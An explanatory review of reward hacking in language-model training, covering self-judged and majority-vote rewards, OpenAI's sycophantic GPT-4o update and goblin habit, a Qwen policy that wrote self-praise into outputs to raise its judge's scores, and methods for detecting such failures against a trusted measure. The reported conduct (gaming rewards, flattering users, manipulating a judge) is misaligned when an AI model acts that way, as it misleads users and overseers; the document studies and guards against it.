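Self-certainty looked unusually stable in this study, although it produced little improvement in many settings. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on mathematics, science and graph problems, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. The early stability that He and colleagues observed is therefore not a general property of the reward. The two studies differ in models, data and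 length of training, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

### When the model judges its own solutions

Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the current version of the model to evaluate its own outputs. Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, close to that of a run rewarded using the true answers. The pattern held across six trials, so the model's evaluations were informative at the start of training.

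Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept increasing while accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic and unrelated to the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question states.

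Adding evaluators didn't prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the model's verdict with those of three frozen models from other developers, which made the reward smoother. Accuracy still fell late in training because the policy found empty justifications that most of the evaluators accepted, and averaging only reduces errors that evaluators don't share.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers was much more effective. For a random fraction of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt before asking whether the solution was correct. Accuracy remained stable throughout the extended training when 10% of prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. They suggest that these examples keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting.

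It is surprising that 1% was enough, since an empty justification could still earn a high reward on the other 99% of problems. The logarithm in the reward may explain it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an evaluator without the true answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 after an honest solution and 0.99 after an empty justification. The justification then earns 0.095 more. An evaluator with the true answer might give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 after an honest, correct solution and 0.00001 after a justification of a wrong answer, so the justification earns 11.5 less. Averaged over all prompts, the justification gains $0.99 \times 0.095 \approx 0.094$ and loses $0.01 \times 11.5 = 0.115$, so honest solutions earn more overall. If the reward were the probability itself, the justification would gain 0.089 and lose only 0.010. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this explanation. If it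 is right, 1% might not be enough to stabilise a reward that can only be 0 or 1, such as majority voting.

A model's verdict can also remain a usable reward without any true answers. In a study by He and colleagues, models checked their own solutions to Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy started to exploit them, but then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. Checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic, whereas finding one requires a search. The result also depended on earlier training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions improved from above 60% to above 80% with either of two checking prompts, but the base model improved with only one of them.

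### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

For accuracy on a large dataset to fall, training on some problems has to change the model's answers to others. Sharpening the answers to each problem separately can't explain the fall. Suppose a model's responses are right 45% of the time on average, and its majority answer is right on 60% of problems. If its answers to every problem converged to the initial majority answer, accuracy would rise to 60% and stay there.

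In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every question. Its responses all agree, so each one gets the full reward of 1. Rahman and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, move towards this state when they trained it on science questions using majority voting. It improved for a while, then converged on a single output and collapsed after 500 steps.

He and colleagues found that collapse depended on the number of training problems. They trained for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, using majority voting. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In three repetitions, all of the runs with 512 problems collapsed and none of the runs with 32 did. Each extra unlabelled problem adds only another majority vote, so adding problems did not help in the way a developer would normally expect extra labels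 to help a reward model.

That explains why extra problems might not help, but not why they do harm. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems through local changes, but has to change its general behaviour when there are many. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more detailed account. In its simplest version, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. The model answers + to problem $i$ with probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, where

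$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, and $v$ affects all of them, with strength $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could represent a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With three responses per vote, the average update pushes $z_i$ in proportion to

$$F(z_i) = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1).$$

This is positive when + is the more likely answer and negative when − is. The push is strongest when the more likely answer has a probability of about 79%, and weakens as that probability rises further.

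Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, all with the same confidence, so their effects on $v$ cancel. If random noise in training then shifts $v$ slightly towards +, the model becomes more confident on the problems that lean towards + and less confident on the others. While its confidence in the leading answer is below 79% on every problem, the problems with higher confidence affect $v$ more, so the effects no longer cancel and the shift grows. Once its confidence is above 79%, those problems affect $v$ less and the shift shrinks.

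The outcome depends on whether the problems pass 79% before the shared shift takes over. Each $u_i$ receives only a $1/N$ share of the updates, so the problems take $N$ times as long to become confident. All the problems contribute to $v$, so the speed at which the shift grows doesn't depend on $N$. If each problem starts with a confidence of $|z_i| = a$, the shift grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda^2F'(a)$ and the confidence at a rate proportional to $F(a)/N$. Dividing the first rate by the second and integrating up to the 79% point gives the total growth of the shift, on a logarithmic scale:

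$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F_{\max}}{F(a)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting confidence of 62%, a small shift grows about twofold with 128 problems, fourteenfold with 512 and nearly two-hundredfold with 1,024. In Ding's simulations with these values, half the runs collapsed with about 536 problems. In collapsed runs, the majority reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of chance. This threshold is close to the one He and colleagues observed, but the match isn't evidence for the theory, because Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model.

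A test on a small neural network supports the mechanism more directly. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. Ding built one version in which no parameter could push all answers the same way, and it collapsed in none of 168 runs. After Ding added a strong shared parameter that could do so, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. An ordinary version with moderate initial accuracy collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six runs with 512 or more.

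The theory was much less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Forecasts based on the network before reward training matched the usual outcome in 71% of conditions, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network that the theory predicted would be almost perfectly stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding attributes part of the error to changes in the network during training. The experiments included no pretrained language model, so the explanation of the results by He and colleagues remains a hypothesis.

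In the theory, adding more problems is dangerous only if the problems mainly share a bias. Becoming more confident about one problem can also make the network more confident in its existing answers to others, so that all of them pass the 79% point sooner. If this effect is strong enough relative to the shared shift, no number of problems causes collapse.

Ding also tried a bonus for giving the two answers equally often across problems. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs of the small network ended up giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had settled on an arbitrary rule that happened to give balanced answers, so checking only for identical answers would have missed the failure.

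### Predicting which models will collapse

He et al. measure how well a model's confidence matches correctness by how long the model trains before it collapses. They compute reward accuracy, the share of responses that get the same reward from the majority vote as they would from the true answer. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which this share drops below 1%. By then, nearly every response matches a majority answer that is wrong.

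Under settings that speed up the collapse, seven models from three families collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also gained more on a set of competition problems from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The step at which a model collapsed, called the Model Collapse Step, predicted this gain better than a common alternative, the difference between the model's success rates with 256 attempts and with one. Measuring it took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on true answers.

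The relation rests on only seven models, and differences between model families could account for part of it. Reward accuracy, as He et al. define it, requires true answers, although they say that the measure needs none. The training itself doesn't require them, but a developer without any labels would need another way to tell that the collapse had happened.

Majority voting had improved only the models with extra mathematical training. Rahman and colleagues provide stronger evidence that earlier training determines the outcome, because they varied that training themselves. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning or only the final solutions, and then trained it by majority voting. The model improved in this second stage only if it had learned from full reasoning. Training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand made the improvement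 larger, but didn't help the model that had learned only final solutions. The reward formula was the same throughout, so the difference came from the model that supplied the votes.

### Where these rewards have worked

The early gains can be large, and a developer who stops training before accuracy falls keeps them. The safest use so far is test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority voting on 40 competition problems. Accuracy rose and then stayed level, both on these problems and on a second set not used in training. With the same method on the 17,000 problems, accuracy rose and then fell as usual.

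Another experiment compared single responses from the trained model with the original model's majority vote over 1,024 responses, using 30 competition problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the original vote was right 50.8% of the time, and single responses after training were right 68.1% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately couldn't have produced these gains, because accuracy would have stopped at the level of the original vote. Training on some problems must have corrected the majority answer on others, so the influence between problems that can cause collapse can also raise accuracy.

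He and colleagues conclude that the method improved the models' real ability. That conclusion calls for some caution, because 17 percentage points is only about five of the 30 problems, and other researchers have raised concerns that the training data for this family of models included test problems. In a further run, they trained on 32 problems chosen because almost every initial majority vote was wrong. Accuracy on two other problem sets still improved, so the model can't have gained by learning correct answers to the training problems. They cite an earlier explanation that the first gains from such rewards come largely from learning the expected output format. This would fit the result and would also limit how much further training can add.

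For larger collections, Ding suggests training on small groups of problems at a time, or starting with problems the model is already confident about. Neither suggestion has been tested yet. Rentschler and Roberts' results support obtaining a small number of true answers instead, at least when the reward is the model's own verdict.

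## Reports from the training of large language models

Developers of large language models have reported similar failures in runs far bigger than the experiments described so far. These reports come from real products and research models, but they are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments, because developers who stop a bad run or withdraw an update seldom repeat it with only the reward changed. The reports also can't show how common the problem is, because unnoticed failures go unreported and publication is selective. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about failed runs, Verma (2026) describes the field's published record as the small fraction of runs that worked.

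### Why DeepSeek used its learned rewards so late

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mostly on rewards that a program could calculate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a program that checked the model's answers to mathematics problems against known answers and ran tests on its code. They avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training. They also wanted to avoid retraining a reward model during the run, the method that prevented lasting exploits in the Atari games, because it would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

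No program could check tasks such as writing, so Guo and colleagues used two reward models for them, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses to questions that didn't require reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's language models, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length so the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour longer answers. They trained the helpfulness model for one pass through this data.

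The last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 used the preference rewards. Guo and colleagues explain that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. By comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an earlier model that used only calculated rewards, for 10,400 steps.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows a run in which the helpfulness reward rose over about 700 steps while the model's success rate on Codeforces programming problems fell. The plot's success-rate axis runs from 28% to 36%, so the rate fell by at most eight percentage points. The supplement attributes the decline to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model.

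Another possible explanation is that training for helpfulness eroded the model's programming ability, which could have happened even with a perfect reward. The reward model had learned to judge helpfulness on questions without reasoning, while Codeforces measures programming. To tell the two explanations apart, DeepSeek would have needed people to judge whether the responses had really become more helpful, but the plot shows only the reward and the programming score.

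The final R1 did better on both kinds of task than the last intermediate version. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The same stage included programming rewards, so it isn't clear how much the 400 steps contributed to the Codeforces gain. The Arena-Hard gain is a weak check on the helpfulness reward, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Some of that gain may come from preferences that DeepSeek-V3 shares with the benchmark's judge, a version of GPT-4.

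### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025), who had criticised that account on his blog as "relatively thin", welcomed the longer second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and that the update added a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.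 The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A change in weights can have this effect even if no signal becomes less accurate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid answer scores 0.88 and the flattering one 0.66, but at 50% the scores are 0.70 and 0.75. The order reverses at a weight of about 44%. OpenAI didn't publish the real weights or explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. A response written during training has no ratings yet, so presumably a trained model predicted them.

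Several checks failed to stop the release:

- OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- The evaluations that could block a release on safety grounds focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

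OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will increase flattery and testing with their ratings will show an improvement. The testers' impressions were less precise but didn't depend on user ratings.

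After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

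Restoring the old model undid all the changes at once, so the success of the rollback doesn't show that the ratings reward was responsible. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

A year later, OpenAI found that a particular reward had led its models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI was investigating users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few of the creature metaphors asked the investigators to include them. OpenAI notes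 that the habit hadn't appeared as a drop in an evaluation or a spike in a training measurement.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a personality called "Nerdy", which was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained part of the difference. To check whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher. This comparison comes closer to testing the cause than anything in the sycophancy accounts, because it examines the reward itself. However, responses that mention goblins may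 also be more playful in other ways. Replacing only the creature in a response and scoring it again would show how much the word itself affected the score.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Even so, mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI also found many examples of the words in the data it used to teach GPT-5.5 by imitation. It describes a loop in which a reward makes the habit more common, the model's responses are used in later training, and that training makes the habit more common still. A reward can therefore affect later models after the developer stops using it.

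OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 although it never offered that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions. OpenAI doesn't report that the models became worse at any task, so this is a mild case, in which a reward for one style gave too much credit to a superficial sign of it.

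### Self-praise in a simulated computer

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, a June 2026 report by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes a policy that learned to influence its judge. The team trained language models to simulate the environments where software agents work, such as a search engine or a computer terminal. The model predicts what the computer would display after an agent's command.

A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward was the sum of these scores, so it ranged from 5 to 25. Some of the data also came with a program that checked the prediction and gave either 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's reward and the program's result with weights of 9 to 1.

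The policy learned to add praise for its own work, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", to the simulated output. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both behaviors raised the judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate.

The Qwen team lists three safeguards. The first is the checking program, which praise can't influence. The second is an instruction to the judge to sort the content by type and require an exact match wherever only one output is correct. The third is software that extracts the predicted output from the response, so the judge never receives the policy's reasoning.

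The safeguards probably differ in strength. Extracting the predicted output removes praise in the reasoning, but this praise was in the output itself. The checking program covers only some of the data, and its weight is small. If the ratio means that the judge's score counts for 90% of the total, failing the check lowers the total by 2.5 points, while praise that raises all five of the judge's scores by one point adds 4.5. The exact-match rule seems the most direct remedy, but it can't cover output that could reasonably take several forms. In describing the self-praise, the team doesn't report how often it occurred before or after these changes.

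The team also tried two other rewards. In one, the judge compared the current policy's prediction and the starting model's with the real output and chose the closer one. Learning was slow because the judge's choices became unreliable when both predictions were plausible. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real computer. This barely worked because the judge's answer meant little when the prediction was nearly identical to the real output. The detailed scores gave the policy more to learn from, although it could also exploit them.

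### The same pattern with a hand-written reward

Verma's book, published in July 2026, describes a similar divergence in a model trained to answer questions by searching a collection of text. The reward was hand-written, not learned. A program computed five quantities from the record of each attempt and added them with fixed weights. The first, F1, measured how closely the answer matched the reference answer. The second rewarded answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three penalized the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

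At step 500, the model's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions, and the training score was rising. By step 1,000, the match rate had fallen to about 19.9%, and the training score was around 0.50. Around step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong output. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the collapse returned at step 1,416.

Verma explains that the model could earn the points for good behaviour without answering correctly. The text describes a model that searched a lot, but the table lists only about one search per question at step 1,000, with 88% of answers supported by the passages. It seems more likely that the model searched once to avoid the penalty and copied words from what it found.

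The remedy was to multiply the other four terms by a quantity that depends on F1:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $A$ is the weighted sum of the other terms. Suppose one answer has $F_1 = 0.4$ and $A = 0.10$, and another has $F_1 = 0.3$ and $A = 0.25$. Simple addition gives 0.50 and 0.55, so the less accurate answer gets the higher reward. The new formula gives about 0.42 and 0.34, which reverses the order. It also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so a model that is likely to fail can search any number of times without lowering its reward.

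Verma reports that the hacking stopped. In a later comparison, a run without the multiplication didn't collapse but performed worse, so the multiplication helped but wasn't the only thing preventing collapse. The size of the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is uncertain, because two later evaluations of a single model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger gap that Verma hasn't reconciled. The later collapse still makes a real decline plausible.

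In Verma's run, the training score rose and accuracy fell even though there was no reward model to train. The pattern looks the same when the reward is learned, so a developer who sees it can't conclude from it that a reward model needed more training.

### Would more training of the reward have helped?

DeepSeek's helpfulness reward is the clearest candidate for an undertrained reward, since it came from a limited set of comparisons. The single pass through the data isn't strong evidence of undertraining, because extra passes didn't help the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on small datasets. New comparisons might have helped, but probably not by much. If the attainable gain grows with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues predict, going from 66,000 comparisons to 660,000 would raise it by about 10%. New comparisons also wouldn't correct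 any preference that DeepSeek-V3 consistently got wrong, because it would judge the new pairs in the same way. DeepSeek could have tested whether more data helped by training reward models on different amounts and checking whether the decline in programming started later with the larger datasets, but the published plot covers only one reward model.

The ratings reward in GPT-4o looks misspecified, because training it on more ratings would make it better at predicting which responses users like, including the flattering ones. The Qwen team's judge followed written instructions, so the remedy was to change those instructions and the judge's inputs. The goblin reward is harder to classify because OpenAI doesn't say whether it was a trained model or a language model with instructions. Low ratings for responses full of unnecessary creatures might have corrected a trained model, but OpenAI would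 have had to rewrite the instructions if the reward relied on them.

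## Detecting the failure by comparison with a trusted measure

People noticed most of the failures described so far because they had a second score to look at. This score, or trusted measure, can be a gold reward model, the overseer's own judgement or a count of completed tasks.

The basic sign of reward hacking is that the internal reward goes up while the trusted score goes down. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) says that a training update induces reward hacking if it raises the policy's expected proxy reward and lowers its expected intended reward. Skalse and colleagues' definition is based on whether any two policies in a set differ in this way. The 2026 definition compares two policies from an actual run, so a developer can apply it by scoring two checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at different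 stages of training).

### Reading the two curves together

| Internal reward | Trusted score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Real improvement on average, which can hide a failure that affects few responses |
| Rises | Flat | The policy is learning something that the trusted measure doesn't credit, or the trusted measure has reached its ceiling |
| Rises | Falls | Overoptimization |
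| Flat and low | Flat | The policy has stopped learning, or never started |
| Flat, near its maximum | Low | The policy has probably finished exploiting the reward |
| Falls | Falls | Unstable training; the policy isn't maximising any reward |
| Falls | Rises | The reward underrates good behaviour, or its scale changed when the developer updated it |

A flat trusted score is the hardest to interpret, because a bad reward and a stalled policy both produce one. Verma's book on failed runs, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a run that stalled for 156 training steps because the task was so hard that every attempt failed. Training compared several attempts at the same prompt and reinforced the better ones. Since no attempt was better than the others, the gradient, which determines each update, was zero throughout, and the reward stayed flat.

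A developer can separate the two cases by checking whether attempts at the same prompt receive different rewards and whether the KL divergence from the starting policy is growing. If neither happens, the policy needs an easier task or a reward that distinguishes between its attempts. If both happen and the trusted score stays flat, the reward is more likely to be the problem. A more direct check is to continue training a copy of the policy on the trusted score for a while. If the copy improves, the policy could still learn and the internal reward was preventing it from improving.

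### Withdrawing the overseer

The grid simulation provides a template for a fuller test:

1. Train the policy on the overseer's reward, and fit the internal reward to the stored scores.
2. Save a frozen copy of the policy, which learns nothing further.
3. Withdraw the overseer and let the original policy continue to learn from its internal reward alone.
4. At intervals, run this policy on held-out tasks and have the overseer score the results without passing the scores to the learner.
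5. Score the frozen copy on the same tasks, along with another copy that has trained for just as long on the overseer's real reward.

The frozen copy shows what would have happened without further learning, and the copy with the real reward, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call the oracle, shows how much there was to learn. Writing $L$, $F$ and $O$ for the scores of the learner, the frozen copy and the oracle, the share of the available gain that the internal reward delivered is

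$$\frac{L-F}{O-F}.$$

If the learner scored 1.6, the frozen copy 1.2 and the oracle 1.7, the share would be 80%. If the learner scored 1.0 instead, the share would be −40%, and the developer would have done better to stop training when the overseer left. The share means little when the oracle barely beats the frozen copy, as in the grid layout where all the agents were at ceiling.

Opryshko and colleagues used the same two comparisons in four gridworlds and three simulated-robot tasks with deliberate flaws in the reward. In one gridworld, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points each time the agent steps on it. Agents that trained on the flawed rewards learned to exploit them. The frozen agents avoided this because they had stopped learning, but they fell well short of the oracle in the robot tasks. Opryshko and colleagues' own method discards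 an experience if the agent's current reward and value estimates predict that learning from it would lead to worse behaviour. It finished about level with the oracle in all seven tasks and reached strong performance sooner in three of them, so the oracle is a reference point rather than a strict upper limit.

Developmental psychologists have used a similar test with children. *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months of age. Each mother told her child not to touch some attractive toys, and the researchers later observed the child for eight minutes without her supervision. Children who had eagerly embraced their mother's rules were more likely to keep them when alone, but cooperation that depended on her prompting had no such link. *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*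 (Kochanska and Aksan) found that eager compliance in toddlers also predicted internalized behaviour at preschool age. Obedience in the mother's presence was therefore a poor guide to behaviour in her absence unless the researchers also recorded whether it was eager or prompted.

### Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward

After oversight ends, a policy that already does the task mostly visits familiar situations, so a harder test is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it from a random start. Ibarz and colleagues did this with Atari games in 2018 as a small part of their study. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examined it systematically. The paper calls the original policy the sampler, because it supplies the clips that judges compare, and calls the new policy the relearner.

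McKinney and colleagues' main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons labelled using the true reward. They varied how long the sampler trained between batches of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward. Samplers that trained for longer did better at the task, but their relearners did worse. Judging the rewards by the samplers' performance would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

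McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns little about the stages between falling over and running, because a sampler that trains for longer soon runs well and nearly all of its clips show good running. A new policy has to pass through those stages. The clips they examined fit this explanation, but they didn't test it by adding comparisons from the missing stages. In a small gridworld, training the sampler for longer didn't significantly harm relearners, so the effect isn't universal.

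A second gridworld showed how much the result can depend on chance. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The samplers rarely entered the outer room, so the learned reward there was largely a guess. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures and hardly changed the samplers' performance.

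The original policy may still be good even if a new agent trained on the learned reward fails. A developer who needs only that policy can keep it and discard the reward. The failure matters if the developer will use the reward to train later models or if the original agent will continue learning from it. The test also needs a control, since the new agent may fail only because the task is hard to learn from scratch. Training a second new agent on the true reward would show whether this is the problem.

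More recent results are mostly better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses preferences to correct a flawed reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the correction. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as before. Doing so avoids the deterioration but leaves the error in the reward, so a retraining test should run at least as long as the developer intends to use the reward.

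### Changing the environment so that proxy and goal come apart

If a proxy and the goal always occur together in the original environment, scoring the agent there can't tell them apart, so evaluators need to build situations in which they differ. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

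The CoinRun agent is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. This differs from reward hacking because the reward in CoinRun was correct, and the agent scored badly on it once the coin had moved. But a learned reward can have the same flaw, giving high reward for reaching the end of the level instead of the coin, and moving the coin exposes this too. The agent's critic, a network that predicts future reward and guides the training of the policy, had this flaw. Across 950 images, it gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

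The critic's values were highest just before the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent went through it and continued to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so the policy hadn't simply adopted the critic's mistake. The internal reward and the policy can fail differently, so testing the first is no substitute for testing the second.

In an earlier example, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a reward model on an expert's moves in a gridworld where reaching a goal block earned 1 point. The model's predictions closely matched the true reward on those moves. In a changed environment with the same reward rule, the model predicted a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and would have led an agent towards an object that destroyed the goal.

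Raw success rates can mislead in these tests, so a changed environment needs a baseline for how often an agent that ignores the goal would reach it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent kept moving to the right after passing the coin, and its small advantage could have come from avoiding hazards better.

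Altering a few training levels can also correct the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Someone still has to think of the right change, which is harder in a complex task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) partly automates the search by favouring training levels where the agent's score is furthest below the best achievable score. These were disproportionately levels that separated the proxy from the goal. In a maze task where only 1% of the available levels separated the two, agents trained this way learned the right goal, while agents trained on randomly drawn levels did not. The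 shortfall depends on the true reward, so a developer with only a learned reward would need trusted scores for the candidate levels.

### Counting false credits in rubric-based training

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published a study that tracked the gap between a learned reward and a trusted measure throughout training. In each run, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as the weak checker or GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. The trusted measure was a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same responses as the checker, so any difference between the two rewards could come only from how the models applied the criteria.

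Every 25 training steps, the researchers scored responses to 300 test questions and looked at what the policy had just learned to satisfy. For criterion $k$ of question $i$ at checkpoint $t$, let $N_{ik}^{(t)}$ be 1 if the checker credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_{ik}^{(t)}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With $w_{ik}$ as the criterion's weight in the rubric, the exploitation rate is

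$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}^{(t)}J_{ik}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}^{(t)}}.$$

If the checker newly credits 40 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%. Requiring all three models to reject a credit makes the count conservative.

| Training run | Checker's agreement with panel | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak checker | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
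| Science, weak checker | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong checker | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong checker | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak checker, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. In the medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same amount, so the problem wasn't limited to the small model.

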